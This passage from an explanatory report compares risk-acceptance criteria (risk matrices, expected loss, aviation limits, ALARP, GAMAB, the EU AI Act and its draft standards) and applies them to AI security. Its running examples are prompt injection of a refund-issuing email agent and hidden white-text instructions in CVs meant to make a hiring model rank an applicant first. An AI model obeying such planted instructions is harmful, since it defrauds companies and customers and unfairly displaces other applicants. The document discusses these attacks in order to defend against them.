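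Published rates go out of date quickly. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 appeared on 1 September, and Mowshowitz (2026) was reviewing their successors by 11 November in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*. The rates are most useful for comparing models on the same test, as with the fall from 5.5% to 2.0%. Even a perfectly accurate success rate would supply only one of the three numbers in the formula, because a laboratory test can't measure how often attackers will try or how much harm a successful attack will do.

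### Risk matrices and scores

Many organisations avoid numerical estimates and use a risk matrix, a grid with likelihood along one side and severity along the other. Each cell has a rating such as low, medium or high. A matrix is quick to fill in and easy to discuss, but it can rank a smaller risk above a larger one.

Suppose the company calls a risk "likely" if it has at least a 10% chance of happening in a year, and "major" if it would cost at least £100,000. A risk that is both gets a high rating, and a risk that is only one of them gets a medium rating. The company estimates that a refund fraud has an 11% chance of happening and would cost £110,000, and that the theft of its customer database has a 9% chance and would cost £5 million. The fraud gets a high rating and the theft a medium one, but the expected annual loss is £12,100 from the fraud and £450,000 from the theft. If the company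 follows the matrix, it will deal with the fraud first, even though the expected loss from the theft is about 37 times larger.

The risk analyst Louis Anthony Cox analyzed such errors mathematically in *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?* (2008) and found that a typical matrix can correctly and unambiguously compare fewer than 10% of randomly chosen pairs of risks. Very different risks can land in the same cell, and a smaller risk can get the higher rating. When frequent risks tend to be mild and rare ones severe, using a matrix to choose between risks can be worse than choosing at random. This is a serious problem for security, where a company may get malicious emails every day but lose its whole database once in a decade, if ever.

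Cox also objected that the inputs are ambiguous. If a leak would usually cost £5,000 but might cost £5 million, one assessor could reasonably call it minor and another major. The rating then depends on how cautious the assessor is, which readers can't tell from the finished matrix.

Replacing the words with scores doesn't solve this. Suppose likelihood and severity each run from 1 to 5, and each step up means ten times as much. Likelihood 1 is once in 1,000 years and severity 1 is £1,000. A risk with likelihood 1 and severity 5 scores 1 × 5 = 5, and its expected loss is £10,000 a year. A risk with likelihood 2 and severity 3 scores 2 × 3 = 6, but its expected loss is only £1,000 a year. On a tenfold scale the company should add the scores instead, which gives 6 and 5 and ranks the risks correctly. Many organisations multiply scores without first deciding what a step means.

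Defining a matrix's bands more precisely helps. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) describes a ten-level matrix by Wisakanto and colleagues, in which each likelihood level covers a stated range of odds and severity runs from marginal to globally catastrophic. Two assessors who disagree can at least see that one means 1 in 100 and the other means 1 in 10,000. Cox recommended using matrices with caution rather than abandoning them. A small company can reasonably use a matrix to separate the trivial risks from the rest, provided that it writes down the figures behind each band and compares the remaining risks by expected loss.

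### When the three numbers depend on one another

The expected-loss formula also has problems. US agencies planning against terrorism have used a version in which risk is the likelihood of an attack (threat) times the likelihood that an attack succeeds (vulnerability) times the resulting loss (consequence). In *Some Limitations of "Risk = Threat × Vulnerability × Consequence" for Risk Analysis of Terrorist Attacks* (2008), Cox objected that the formula leaves out links between the three numbers.

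The email agent's 20 attempts and 5% success rate might be averages of two kinds of year. In a quiet year, attackers make ten attempts and 1% succeed. In a bad year, someone has published a method that works, so attackers make 30 attempts and 9% succeed. If the two kinds of year are equally common, the averages are still 20 attempts and 5%. But the company suffers 0.1 successful attacks in an average quiet year and 2.7 in an average bad one, or 1.4 a year overall. Its expected loss is £560,000, not the £400,000 it would get by multiplying the averages. Attackers are drawn to methods that work, so the formula will often underestimate the loss.

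Cox also argued that adding up the estimates for separate targets may give the wrong total. Suppose the company has two identical agents, each with an expected loss of £400,000, and buys a filter for one. By the formula, its total expected loss falls from £800,000 to £480,000. If the attackers notice and send all 40 emails to the other agent, the total is £800,000 again and the company has wasted its money. The company would not have discovered this by ranking the agents by risk. Cox preferred models in which the defender moves first and the attacker then chooses the best reply, though these need assumptions about what attackers want and know.

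A company can allow for some of these links without such a model. It can calculate the loss separately for quiet and bad years, and it can consider where attackers would go next before it buys a defence. In this example, cutting both agents' privileges would have been the better defence, because an attacker who moved from one agent to the other would face the same limit.

### Quantitative models of cyberattacks with AI

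An organisation can estimate a probability distribution, which gives the chance of each possible size of loss, instead of a rating or a single average. Researchers at SaferAI and several other organisations have tried this for cyberattacks. Murray, Barrett and colleagues describe the method, and *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) applies it to nine scenarios. The scenarios concern people using AI to cause harm, not attacks on AI systems, but a company could use the same steps for its email agent.

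The researchers defined nine scenarios by attacker, target and method, ranging from amateur phishing to espionage by the most capable states. Each scenario has four factors: the number of attackers, the attempts each makes in a year, the probability of success and the damage per success. For the email agent, 20 attempts might mean four attackers who each try five times. The researchers separated these two factors because AI could both attract new attackers and let existing ones work faster.

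They then split the probability of success into steps. The email agent's filter might miss half of all malicious emails, the model might obey 20% of those that get through, and a check on outgoing email might miss half of the resulting leaks. Multiplying these probabilities (0.5 × 0.2 × 0.5) gives the 5% success rate. They have to estimate each probability assuming that the attacker has completed the previous step, since an email disguised well enough to pass the filter may also be more likely to fool the model.

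The next step is to estimate the baseline, which here means the risk when attackers get little or no help from AI. The researchers drew on past incidents and data from police, government agencies and security companies, and an expert reviewed each model. To test the review, they secretly falsified three of the 12 probabilities that one reviewer received, along with the reasons given for them. The reviewer objected to all three, which is encouraging, although they tested only one person.

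The marginal risk is the risk that AI adds to this baseline. To estimate it, the researchers used two sets of hacking tasks, Cybench and BountyBench, as measures of an AI model's ability. They asked experts to estimate each factor, assuming that a given task was the hardest one an AI model could reliably complete. The experts gave a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, and their confidence that the truth lay within that range. They then discussed their answers and estimated again. The researchers approached 43 cybersecurity experts, and nine took part. Those nine covered only one scenario, ransomware attacks on small businesses. For the other eight scenarios, the researchers had a language model play five different experts.

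The last step combines the estimates. For a quantity with no natural maximum, such as the number of attempts, the researchers fit a curve with a mean of (a + 4m + b)/6, where a is the lowest possible value, m the most likely and b the highest. If the email agent's company thinks 15 attempts most likely but anything from 5 to 55 possible, the mean is (5 + 60 + 55)/6 = 20. The mean is above the best guess because the number could be far higher but not much lower. A computer then runs a Monte Carlo simulation, in which it picks a value for every factor from these curves, multiplies the values, and repeats this many times. Each round uses only one expert's estimates, so that a pessimist's figures stay together.

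In seven of the nine scenarios, the estimated risk was higher with the best AI models of October 2025 than without AI, and higher still with a hypothetical model that could complete all the benchmark tasks. The estimate fell below the baseline for state espionage and for ransomware against large companies, but this is weak evidence that AI reduces those risks. Murray and colleagues attribute the lower estimates partly to the simulated experts, which predicted that AI tools would hinder these attackers and often gave narrower ranges than the baseline.

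Human experts and experts simulated by language models could be compared only on the small-business ransomware scenario. The simulated experts' probabilities were within 6% of the human ones on average, but their estimates of quantities such as damage were up to 70% lower. These gaps grow when the estimates are multiplied together, and the human experts' estimate of the total increase in risk was in some cases more than ten times as large. The human experts also made mistakes. One apparently overlooked the baseline and estimated a value for attackers with AI that was a third of it.

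Some of the simplifications make the estimates too high. The researchers assume that attackers have full access to an AI model's abilities and that defenders don't adapt. Others make the estimates too low. The ranges express uncertainty about the average loss, not the chance of an exceptionally bad year, and rare disasters may account for much of the true average. The models also leave out entirely new kinds of attack, and they don't link the number of attackers to the probability of success, which is the problem Cox identified. Nobody knows how far these errors cancel out.

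Murray and colleagues advise against basing decisions on the exact figures yet. They argue that numbers are still worth publishing because experts can see exactly where they disagree, and because events can prove a number wrong. If a model predicts ten times as much damage and the damage hardly changes, someone has to revise the model. A prediction that damage will rise "significantly" is much harder to refute. This is a good reason to build such models, but a company choosing a filter this month can't wait for the revisions. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling*, a workshop paper from September 2026, lists these two papers among the few publications that provide a method for modelling AI-enabled risks, so there is little else to check them against.

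### Risks without usable probabilities

The main objection to all these estimates is that some risks can't be given a useful probability. Past averages are a poor guide to attackers, who may choose a target because its owner thought an attack unlikely and left it unprotected. An attack that has never happened has no past cases to count. Murray and colleagues meet this problem when they consider amateurs attacking a uranium processing plant. The baseline has no attackers and no attempts, so nobody can say how many times more common AI would make such attacks. An expert can still supply a number, but it may be only a guess that looks like a measurement.

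One reply is to use ranges. Suppose the company knows only that its email agent will meet between 5 and 200 attempts a year and that between 1% and 20% will succeed. At £400,000 per success, the expected loss is between £20,000 and £16 million, which is too wide a range for setting a budget. With reduced privileges, the range is £500 to £400,000. If the company can bear a loss of £400,000, it can prefer the reduced privileges without a better estimate. More formal methods calculate with ranges throughout, but Murray and colleagues chose not to use them because the computation can be demanding.

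Comparing options often requires less knowledge than estimating the risk. With the original figures, each attempt costs the company an average of £4,000 with the filter (1% of £400,000) and £500 with reduced privileges (5% of £10,000). The average loss is therefore eight times higher with the filter, whether there are 5 attempts or 5,000. To match reduced privileges, the filter would have to let through no more than one attempt in 800.

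The company can also work backwards from a price. If the filter costs £60,000 a year and saves £16,000 per attempt, it pays for itself once there are four attempts a year. The company then only needs to judge whether it expects at least four, and can leave open whether the number is closer to 20 or 50. Avoiding probabilities altogether, as some suggest, wouldn't remove the need for this judgement, because deciding whether to buy the filter already implies a view about how many attempts are coming.

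Scenarios are more useful for attacks without precedent. The company could ask what would happen if someone controlled its agent from Friday evening to Monday morning, and who would notice. It might discover that nobody checks the accounts at weekends, which is worth knowing however unlikely the attack is. But people have to think of the scenario first, and Ziosi and colleagues find that most organisations don't systematically list the ways people could misuse their AI systems. Without probabilities, the company also can't use scenarios to decide which of 30 alarming possibilities to spend money on.

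A limit on the worst-case loss requires the least information about attackers. If the email agent can lose at most £10,000 before staff notice, the directors can decide, without forecasting anyone's behaviour, whether they could bear that loss ten times a year. The main uncertainty is then whether the limit works. Engineers can test this, for instance by trying to issue a refund of £101 and seeing whether the program refuses it.

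Limits help much less with the harm that the most capable AI models could do to others. A developer can cap the refunds its agent issues but not the damage from a weapon that a stranger builds with its model's advice. The likelihood of such an event is hard to estimate and its impact is hard to bound, so the expected loss may depend almost entirely on a guess about the rarest outcomes. Developers can allow for some of this uncertainty with safety margins, but they still have to decide how large a margin is enough.

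## Criteria for acceptable risk from established safety regulation

For decades, regulators of aircraft, nuclear plants and railways have had to decide how much risk is acceptable. They set fixed limits, compare new systems with older ones, and weigh a risk against the cost of reducing it. Companies often also consider whether they could survive the loss. Most of these criteria concern accidents that kill people, so they apply to attacks on AI systems only by analogy.

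### One in a billion per flight-hour

The simplest criterion is a numerical limit on risk. The FAA's *System Design and Analysis* (2024), guidance from the US Federal Aviation Administration for makers of large aircraft, gives such limits for failures of aircraft systems. A failure is catastrophic if it would kill two or more people, usually with the loss of the aircraft. Each kind of catastrophic failure should have an average probability on the order of one in a billion per flight-hour or less. For failures that would kill or seriously injure only a few people, the limit is one in ten million per flight-hour.

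The limit of one in a billion flight-hours goes back to British work on Concorde in the 1960s. The aviation authority put the rate of severe accidents at about one per million flight-hours and roughly estimated that a tenth of them came from faults in aircraft systems. It concluded that such faults should cause fewer than one severe accident in ten million flight-hours. It was impractical to check this by adding up every possible failure, so the authority assumed that an aircraft had at most 100 kinds of catastrophic failure and divided the limit equally among them.

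A fixed limit gives every passenger the same minimum protection, and a manufacturer can't exceed it by arguing that a cheaper design would lower fares. The FAA adopted the numbers in 1982 so that adding safety-critical systems to aircraft wouldn't make catastrophic accidents more likely. But the limit applies to each kind of failure separately, so the total risk can grow as aircraft become more complex. An aircraft with 1,000 kinds of catastrophic failure, each exactly at the limit, would have one such accident per million flight-hours, ten times the intended total. The limit also doesn't account for benefits, so it could exclude a device that prevents more deaths than it causes.

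Nobody can test for a failure rate of one in a billion flight-hours, because one aircraft would have to fly for about 114,000 years to log that many hours. Engineers instead calculate the rate by multiplying the probabilities of more common failures. If the main part fails once in a million flight-hours, and its backup has a hidden fault one time in 1,000, both fail together once in a billion flight-hours, provided the failures are independent. In addition to this calculation, the FAA requires that no single failure be catastrophic, and it won't accept a calculation if experience suggests that the failure can happen.

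### Tolerable risk and ALARP

A company that meets a fixed limit has no reason to reduce risk further. UK safety law provides a reason through the principle that risks should be as low as reasonably practicable (ALARP). The fullest account of ALARP is *The tolerability of risk from nuclear power stations* (1992), by the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), which regulates workplace safety. HSE first published it in 1988, after a public inquiry into the Sizewell B nuclear power station asked for guidelines on how much risk was tolerable.

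HSE divides risks into three regions. Risks in the top region are intolerable, and no ordinary benefit can justify them. An employer must meet the basic standard even if doing so puts it out of business. Risks in the bottom region are broadly acceptable, and the employer needs to keep up its precautions but not look for new ones. A risk in the middle region is tolerable only if the employer has made it as low as reasonably practicable. HSE uses "tolerable" to mean that people live with the risk for some benefit, while expecting someone to keep it under review and reduce it further where possible.

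For a member of the public, the upper line is a 1 in 10,000 chance of death per year and the lower line is 1 in 1,000,000. HSE began with workers and found that about 1 in 1,000 a year was the most that any substantial group ordinarily accepted. It set the public's limit ten times lower, which happened to match the average risk of dying in a traffic accident. The lower line is roughly the risk of electrocution at home. HSE's *Reducing Risks, Protecting People* later extended the approach beyond nuclear power, and Risktec reports that hazardous industries internationally now generally use the same figures.

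The aviation limit of one in a billion and HSE's lower line of one in a million use different units, so the aviation limit is not simply a thousand times stricter. It covers one kind of failure during one hour of flight. If an aircraft had 100 kinds of catastrophic failure, all exactly at the limit, a passenger who flew 100 hours a year would have a 1 in 100,000 chance each year of being in such an accident, which is ten times HSE's lower line.

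In the middle region, an employer must pay for a safety measure unless its cost is grossly disproportionate to the risk. HSE traces this weighing of risk against precautions to *Edwards v. The National Coal Board*, a case about whether a mine's owner should have secured the roof and sides of an underground road. HSE expects proportionately more spending on higher risks. Just below the level at which risk becomes intolerable, an employer may have to make a considerable effort for a marginal improvement, while near the bottom of the region it may not have to spend anything.

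*The UK regulatory approach to the management of risks* gives the moral basis for these criteria: people must balance safety against the benefits they would otherwise forgo, but they also want risks controlled fairly. The upper limit on individual risk protects someone who lives next to a power plant, however many others benefit from its electricity. But this limit can fail to account for accidents that kill hundreds of people at once. HSE therefore considers such accidents separately and suggests that society tolerates at most a 1 in 1,000 chance of one per year. It based this figure partly on the specification for the Thames Barrier, which protects London from floods.

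### The dispute over gross disproportion

Critics in the UK say ALARP encourages too much caution. The Nuclear Regulatory Taskforce's *Nuclear Regulatory Review 2025* (2025) found many costly measures that went far beyond what ALARP requires, often with little or no cost-benefit analysis. Operators rarely challenge a regulator because they fear delay and damage to their reputation, so each demanding decision becomes the new standard. The taskforce proposes replacing the test of gross disproportion with a test of whether a measure is proportionate. Nail (2025), in *A proportionate approach to Health & Safety risk*, cites a 2011 remark in the UK's highest court that the gross disproportion test was an "unjustified gloss" on the law. Nail's firm had proposed substantially the same replacement to the taskforce.

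According to Innovation News Network's *Reforming nuclear regulation* (2026), the government accepted all 47 of the taskforce's recommendations in March. But in *Government ‘slow walking’ on delivering nuclear regulatory overhaul*, Wangmo (2026) reported at the end of September that clarifications of some risk definitions were more than 90 days late.

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission wants to drop a similar principle for radiation, "as low as reasonably achievable", after 50 years. Brumfiel (2026), in *Nuclear regulator prepares to abandon a decades-old radiation safety rule*, quotes a radiation physicist who considers the principle fair but says that in practice it forced companies into ever stricter measures, and that people disagree about what is reasonable. McDermott (2026), in *As Trump boosts nuclear power, regulators seek to eliminate a longstanding radiation*, explains that the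 maximum doses would stay the same, but a "graded approach" would replace the duty to keep exposure below them where practical. HSE had both a fixed limit and a duty to go below it because the limit may depend on what inspectors can measure accurately, even when companies could do better.

Much of the taskforce's complaint is about people who never compared costs with benefits, and a new test won't make them start. The change would matter more in close cases. Gross disproportion requires an employer who isn't sure that a measure is worth its cost to pay for it anyway, and simple proportionality would remove that presumption in favour of safety. This would be especially important for AI security, where nearly every estimate is uncertain.

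### At least as safe as the old system

European railways also use a criterion called GAMAB, from the French *globalement au moins aussi bon*, "overall at least as good". It requires a new transport system to be at least as safe overall as the one it replaces. Because the comparison is overall, engineers can accept more accidents of one kind in exchange for fewer of another. For example, a driverless metro could meet the criterion with more door accidents than the old trains if it had sufficiently fewer collisions.

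The moral basis of GAMAB is that passengers already accept the old system's risk, and a new system shouldn't leave them worse off. Under GAMAB, the regulator also doesn't have to put a price on a life. The principle is little help when the old system was dangerous or when there wasn't one. Marginal risk, a related idea in AI developers' frameworks, also depends on the choice of baseline.

Even the unit for comparing an AI email agent with human staff is disputable. Suppose a company's customer-service staff answer 60,000 emails a year and lose £120,000 to fraudsters who deceive them, while an AI agent answers 120,000 emails a year and loses £180,000. The agent loses more per year but less per email (£1.50, compared with £2 for the staff). The loss per email is misleading here because it falls whenever more honest customers write, even if attackers steal as much as before.

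### Costs, benefits and survival

Cost-benefit analysis recommends a safety measure if its expected benefits exceed its cost. The moral argument for this is that resources are limited, so money spent on a tiny risk can't be spent on a larger one. The taskforce's best-known example comes from wildlife law, not ALARP. The high-speed railway HS2 built a £100 million tunnel to protect about 300 rare bats. Even if the railway would have killed them all, the tunnel cost more than £300,000 per bat, about a sixth of the value the Treasury puts on a human life.

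Some harms are hard to put a price on. HSE suggested that a full account of a nuclear accident would include the lost land and equipment, the shock to social and political life, and the deaths, with extra weight if many people died at once. It doubted that anyone could estimate all of this. Cost-benefit analysis also leaves out who bears the costs and who benefits. HSE's example is a dam, which endangers the people living nearby and benefits people much further away. If the total benefit is large enough, the dam passes the analysis even if the people below it get nothing.

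Risk-bearing capacity is how much an organisation can lose and still survive. The rule is to refuse any risk whose plausible worst outcome exceeds that amount, however small the average loss. Its moral basis is the directors' duty to employees, owners and creditors, who all suffer if the company fails. In the earlier example of the email agent with reduced privileges, 200 attempts a year produce an expected loss of £100,000, but the company would lose £2 million if every attempt succeeded. A company with £500,000 in reserve could afford the expected loss but would not survive the worst case. Before accepting the risk, it should use an ordinary program to cap total refunds.

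This criterion works badly when other people bear the harm. A company with large reserves can afford the cost of harming many people, and one with few assets can go bankrupt and leave its victims uncompensated.

### A £100,000 risk under ALARP

UK law applies ALARP to people's safety, but a company could apply the same reasoning to the email agent's expected loss of £100,000 a year. Suppose a second check on refunds costs £30,000 a year and halves the loss. The company should add it, because it saves £50,000 a year. If a further measure costs £400,000 and saves £20,000 of the remaining £50,000, the company may decline it, because it costs 20 times what it saves.

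The company may decline the expensive measure only if the remaining risk is below the intolerable level. If the directors had decided beforehand never to run an agent with an expected loss above £40,000 a year, an expected loss of £50,000 a year would be intolerable. The company would then have to buy the expensive measure, find a cheaper one, give the agent less to do or switch it off.

A measure that costs £40,000 and saves £20,000 fails a cost-benefit test, but ALARP might still require it if the risk were high, because a cost of twice the benefit may not be grossly disproportionate. If the company bears the entire loss itself, though, it would be odd to make it spend £40,000 to save £20,000. ALARP's bias towards safety makes much more sense when the people making the decision are not the ones who would suffer.

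### When customers bear the loss

Suppose now that customers bear £90,000 of the £100,000, because thieves use their details to borrow money in their names. The company bears the other £10,000. The £30,000 check still halves everyone's losses. The criteria now give different answers about whether the company should buy it:

| Criterion | Company bears the whole loss | Customers bear 90% |
|---|---|---|
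| Cost-benefit analysis for the company alone | Buy; it saves £50,000 | Don't buy; it saves the company £5,000 |
| Cost-benefit analysis for everyone | Buy | Buy |
| ALARP by analogy | Buy | Buy, and consider the £40,000 measure too |
| GAMAB, compared with staff who lost £120,000 a year | No need to buy | No need to buy; the total is still lower |
| Risk-bearing capacity, with £500,000 in reserve | Cap the worst year first, as it could cost £2 million | No need to buy; the worst year costs the company £200,000 |

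The risk-bearing capacity criterion becomes more lenient as more of the harm moves from the company to its customers. Customers would lose £1.8 million in the worst year, which doesn't threaten the company's survival unless they sue. GAMAB doesn't account for this shift either, because it compares total losses. These have fallen, although fraudsters now take customers' money by deceiving the agent, where they used to take the company's money by deceiving staff.

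The average risk can also be low while one person is in great danger. Suppose the violent former partner of the woman in the earlier example tries to trick the agent into revealing her address. He has a 1 in 50 chance of getting it this year, and a 1 in 20 chance of killing her if he does. Her risk of death is then 1 in 1,000 a year, ten times HSE's limit for the risk a large industrial plant may impose on any member of the public. By that standard, the company must reduce the risk or stop, whatever the cost. In a cost-benefit analysis that values a life at about £2 million, however, her protection is worth only £2,000 a year, so a £30,000 measure that protected nobody else would fail.

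HSE also warns against applying a risk figure to the wrong group. The average Briton's risk of dying while hang-gliding is meaningless, because only people who go hang-gliding are at risk. Likewise, the company can't average the danger from this man over its 100,000 customers, because he is looking for only one of them.

### What carries over to AI security

The figures from aviation and nuclear power depend on failure data for parts such as valves and pumps. HSE had difficulty with software, and wrote in 1992 that the best claim anyone could justify for a safety-critical program was about one failure per 10,000 demands. To support such a claim for an email agent with 95% confidence, a company would need to run about 30,000 realistic test attacks without any succeeding.

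The figures also depend on designs that change slowly. The FAA's probability values have stayed the same since Concorde, and aircraft of one type fly for decades while evidence accumulates. A company's AI supplier, however, may replace its model within months. Ziosi and colleagues attribute the lack of stable scientific consensus on frontier AI to this pace of change, and note that most risk management standards for AI predate general-purpose systems.

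The most important limitation of these safety criteria is that they don't account for an adversary. The FAA's definition of external events covers storms and bird strikes but excludes sabotage and similar intentional acts, and its guidance lists separate documents for aircraft security. Attackers undermine the assumption that failures are independent, since one well-chosen wording can defeat both an email agent's filter and the model behind it. HSE noticed a milder version of this problem without an attacker, when programmers working separately on the same task sometimes made similar mistakes.

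This problem is worse when companies share a supplier. HSE pointed out that a country with many reactors has to consider their combined risk, because any one could cause a major accident. Similarly, if 10,000 companies use the same AI model, each company's risk may be tolerable by itself, but an attack that works against the model could reach all of them in the same week. No company would find this combined risk by applying ALARP to its own agent.

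The rule that no single failure may be catastrophic transfers much better. The FAA tells manufacturers to assume that any one part will fail, however reliable it is, so they can apply the rule without estimating a probability. For the email agent, the company would assume that the model obeys the attacker and check what else prevents serious harm. HSE describes using a simpler, hardwired system to back up a computer that shuts down a reactor. An ordinary program that enforces a refund cap backs up an AI model in the same way.

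Companies can also borrow HSE's use of good practice. Under ALARP, most employers don't have to calculate a risk of death, because HSE publishes standards and guidance on what it considers reasonably practicable for particular kinds of work. The UK code and ETSI's standard could serve the same purpose for a small company with an AI agent, although, unlike HSE's guidance, neither is based on decades of accident investigations.

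### False authority and discipline

The case against using these criteria for AI security is that precise numbers look better founded than they are. The aviation limit depends on a rough guess that systems cause a tenth of severe accidents and on an assumption that there are 100 failure conditions. HSE calls its own estimates "unavoidably broad". Even industries with good data can misuse such figures, a complaint Stanley, Nicholls and colleagues make in *Risk tolerability targets; misconceived, misunderstood and misapplied*. An AI security team can mislead itself more easily. The expected loss from the email agent, even with reduced privileges, could be anywhere from £500 to £400,000 a year, so a manager who wants to launch can choose an estimate that falls below almost any limit.

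Aviation's experience is only a partial answer. The FAA says that safety in service remains acceptable, but it credits the combination of fail-safe design, engineering judgement and numerical criteria, so the one-in-a-billion figure might have achieved little by itself.

The case for the criteria is that people can argue about a published number and change it, which is harder to do with a promise to keep risks "low". HSE's 1988 document was open to examination at the public inquiry into a proposed reactor at Hinkley Point. The inspector, Michael Barnes, wanted a limit of 1 in 100,000 a year for the public, ten times stricter than HSE's. HSE kept its general limit but adopted his figure as the benchmark for new nuclear power stations.

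The criteria can also improve a decision when the estimates are poor, if the company checks whether the decision depends on those estimates. The FAA requires manufacturers that can't validate their data either to build in extra caution or to show that the uncertainty doesn't change the conclusion. If the email agent's losses were £400,000 a year, the top of the range, the £30,000 check would save £200,000. The £400,000 measure would then save another £80,000 if it still removed two-fifths of the remaining loss. It would cost five times what it saved, so it fails a cost-benefit test throughout the range. The check pays for itself only if the yearly loss is at least £60,000, so the directors need to debate whether the loss is that high.

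## Acceptance criteria in AI law and developers' frameworks

The EU's AI Act requires residual risk to be acceptable for AI systems that it classes as high-risk. These include systems used in hiring, education, credit assessment, law enforcement and critical infrastructure, and AI built into products such as medical devices. The companies that develop the most capable models have also written their own criteria. Most of these criteria concern harm that an AI system could do to people, and they address attacks on AI systems mainly as one possible cause of that harm.

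### Article 9 of the AI Act

The European Commission's *Article 9*, which gives the law as amended in July 2026, requires a company that sells an AI system for ranking job applicants, for example, to identify the known and reasonably foreseeable risks to people's health, safety or fundamental rights. The company must also consider foreseeable misuse and adopt measures against the risks. These measures must be enough that the residual risk from each hazard, and the system's overall residual risk, "is judged to be acceptable".

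The Act puts the measures in much the same order as ISO/IEC Guide 51. The company first has to eliminate or reduce risks through design, as far as technically feasible. Where appropriate, it then adds controls for the risks it couldn't eliminate. It also has to give employers information and, if they need it, training. For example, an applicant might use white text on a white page to hide an instruction telling the model to rank their CV first. The company could design the system to pass the model only the text a person would see. It could also flag CVs whose rank looks odd and warn employers that applicants may try to manipulate the ranking, but it can't rely on the warning instead of the redesign.

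"Technically feasible" sounds stricter than ALARP because it doesn't mention cost, but Article 9 covers only risks that the provider can "reasonably" reduce through design, development or technical information. A company could therefore argue that a ruinously expensive redesign isn't reasonable. Read literally, this limit also excludes any risk that no reasonable design, development or information could reduce, so the provider wouldn't have to judge whether that risk is acceptable. Prompt injection is still covered, since design can reduce it even if nobody can fully prevent it.

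The Act doesn't define "acceptable". Article 9 contains no figure, no comparison with older systems and no rule for weighing risks against benefits. Its testing rule comes closest to an acceptance criterion. Before the system goes on sale, the company must choose metrics and probabilistic thresholds that suit the system's purpose, then test the system against them. The company might decide that hidden text may change an applicant's rank in no more than one test in 1,000. A competitor could choose one in 50, because Article 9 doesn't set the threshold.

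### The draft European standards

European standards are supposed to supply the detail. Once the EU has cited a standard in its Official Journal, a company that follows it is presumed to meet the corresponding legal requirements. iTeh Standards' *AI Risk Management* presents the May 2026 draft of the risk management standard, prEN 18228. The draft requires providers to set objective criteria for acceptable risk but specifies no acceptable levels. It has a separate process for setting the criteria for overall residual risk. Requiring providers to write down what they mean by "acceptable" is an improvement, but two providers can still define it very differently.

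The draft's definitions fix some of the gaps in Guide 51. Harm includes interference with fundamental rights, even if the victim loses nothing and never finds out. Reading a stranger's personal information without consent is therefore harm, whereas Guide 51 would not count a leaked order history as harm. Under the draft, foreseeable misuse can also be intentional, and a cyber threat can count as a hazard.

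Including rights makes the criteria harder to set. The draft distinguishes qualified rights, which the law sometimes allows others to limit, from absolute rights, which nobody may ever limit. A provider can hardly name an acceptable number of violations of an absolute right. Yet no system is free of risk, so the provider may still have to decide what probability of a violation is acceptable.

A second draft, CEN-CENELEC's prEN 18282 (*Artificial intelligence*), covers attacks on high-risk AI systems, such as poisoning, evasion and the theft of confidential data. It states that nobody can eliminate all cybersecurity risks. If a protective technique isn't reasonably attainable, the provider can use another and justify the choice in its documentation. Providers feed the security risks they find into their overall risk management.

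This second draft takes two definitions from EU law. It defines risk as the probability and severity of harm, as in the AI Act. Its definition of cybersecurity risk, adapted from the EU's Cyber Resilience Act, is potential loss or disruption from an incident, with a note about harm to an organisation. The distinction matters for the hiring system because an applicant who cheats the ranking may take a job from a better applicant without causing the provider any loss.

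Neither standard is finished. The European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC missed their August 2025 deadline, and the European Commission cited the delay as its reason for allowing more time before the high-risk rules apply. According to the National Law Review, an amendment in force since 27 July 2026 postponed the rules for stand-alone systems, such as hiring software, from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. The European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* gives 2 August 2028 as the start date for the rules on AI built into regulated products.

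The new schedule is still tight. CEN and CENELEC plan to publish the security standard in January 2027 and the risk management standard on 30 March 2027, about eight months before the first deadline. The public could comment on the risk management standard until 11 November, according to DIN, the German standards body (*AI Risk Management*, 2026).

### Criteria set in advance under the EU Code of Practice

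Authorities have been able to enforce the Act's rules for general-purpose AI models since August 2026. Developers of the most capable models can use a voluntary Code of Practice to comply. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, calls its chapter on safety and security the clearest statement so far of how the EU expects these developers to test and secure their models. The Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* reproduces the text. In an accompanying statement, the chairs who led the drafting say they assumed that only 5 to 15 companies would have to meet these obligations.

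The chapter concerns "systemic risks", meaning large-scale harm that a model could cause, for example by helping someone make a biological weapon. For each risk, the developer defines tiers based on the model's capabilities, which must be measurable and include at least one tier higher than the model has reached. The developer must also explain why using these tiers ensures that each risk, and the overall risk, is acceptable.

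If the risk isn't acceptable, the developer may not proceed. It has to withhold, restrict, withdraw or recall the model as necessary, add safeguards and then reassess the risk. The developer must also estimate when a model will pass the highest tier its models have reached so far, so that it can prepare the safeguards in time.

AI Frontiers' *How the EU's Code of Practice Advances AI Safety* (2025) argues that the tiers are valuable because they make companies decide in advance which levels of capability are unacceptable. That is harder to do honestly once a finished model is waiting for release. But each company writes its own tiers, and the Code requires only that they be "appropriate", so a company could set them high enough that its models would not reach an unacceptable tier for years. The main check is that the company has to justify its tiers to the EU's AI Office.

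### A safety margin for uncertainty

The Code requires developers to leave a safety margin when they apply their criteria. The margin should take into account three kinds of uncertainty: the model may improve after the assessment, the assessment may have missed something, and the safeguards may fail or attackers may get around them.

Suppose a developer's tier begins at 50% on a set of hacking tasks, and its new model completes 38%. With earlier models, outside experts later got scores up to 8 percentage points higher than the developer's own testers did. The developer also expects better tools to add 6 points before the next assessment. Adding both to the score gives 52%, so the developer should treat the tier as reached, even though the measured score is 12 points below it.

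The 8 points come from experience, and the Code mentions the accuracy of similar past assessments. The 6 points are a forecast. A developer that wants to release the model could forecast 3 points instead and stay at 49%. The Code sets no size for the margin and requires only that it suit the risk. A reviewer can at least compare last year's forecast with what happened.

Such a margin also protects only against errors in the score. If a model that completes 40% of the tasks is already dangerous, the tier is set too high, and the developer could release a dangerous model even after measuring the score perfectly.

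### Thresholds at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind

The Code's tiers are a form of capability threshold, a level of model ability that triggers specified safeguards or stops a release. Developers were using such thresholds before the Code existed. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Governance* (2025) lists safety frameworks from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI. These frameworks cover severe harm that a model could do, so a mail-order company can't use them to decide how often its email agent may obey a planted instruction.

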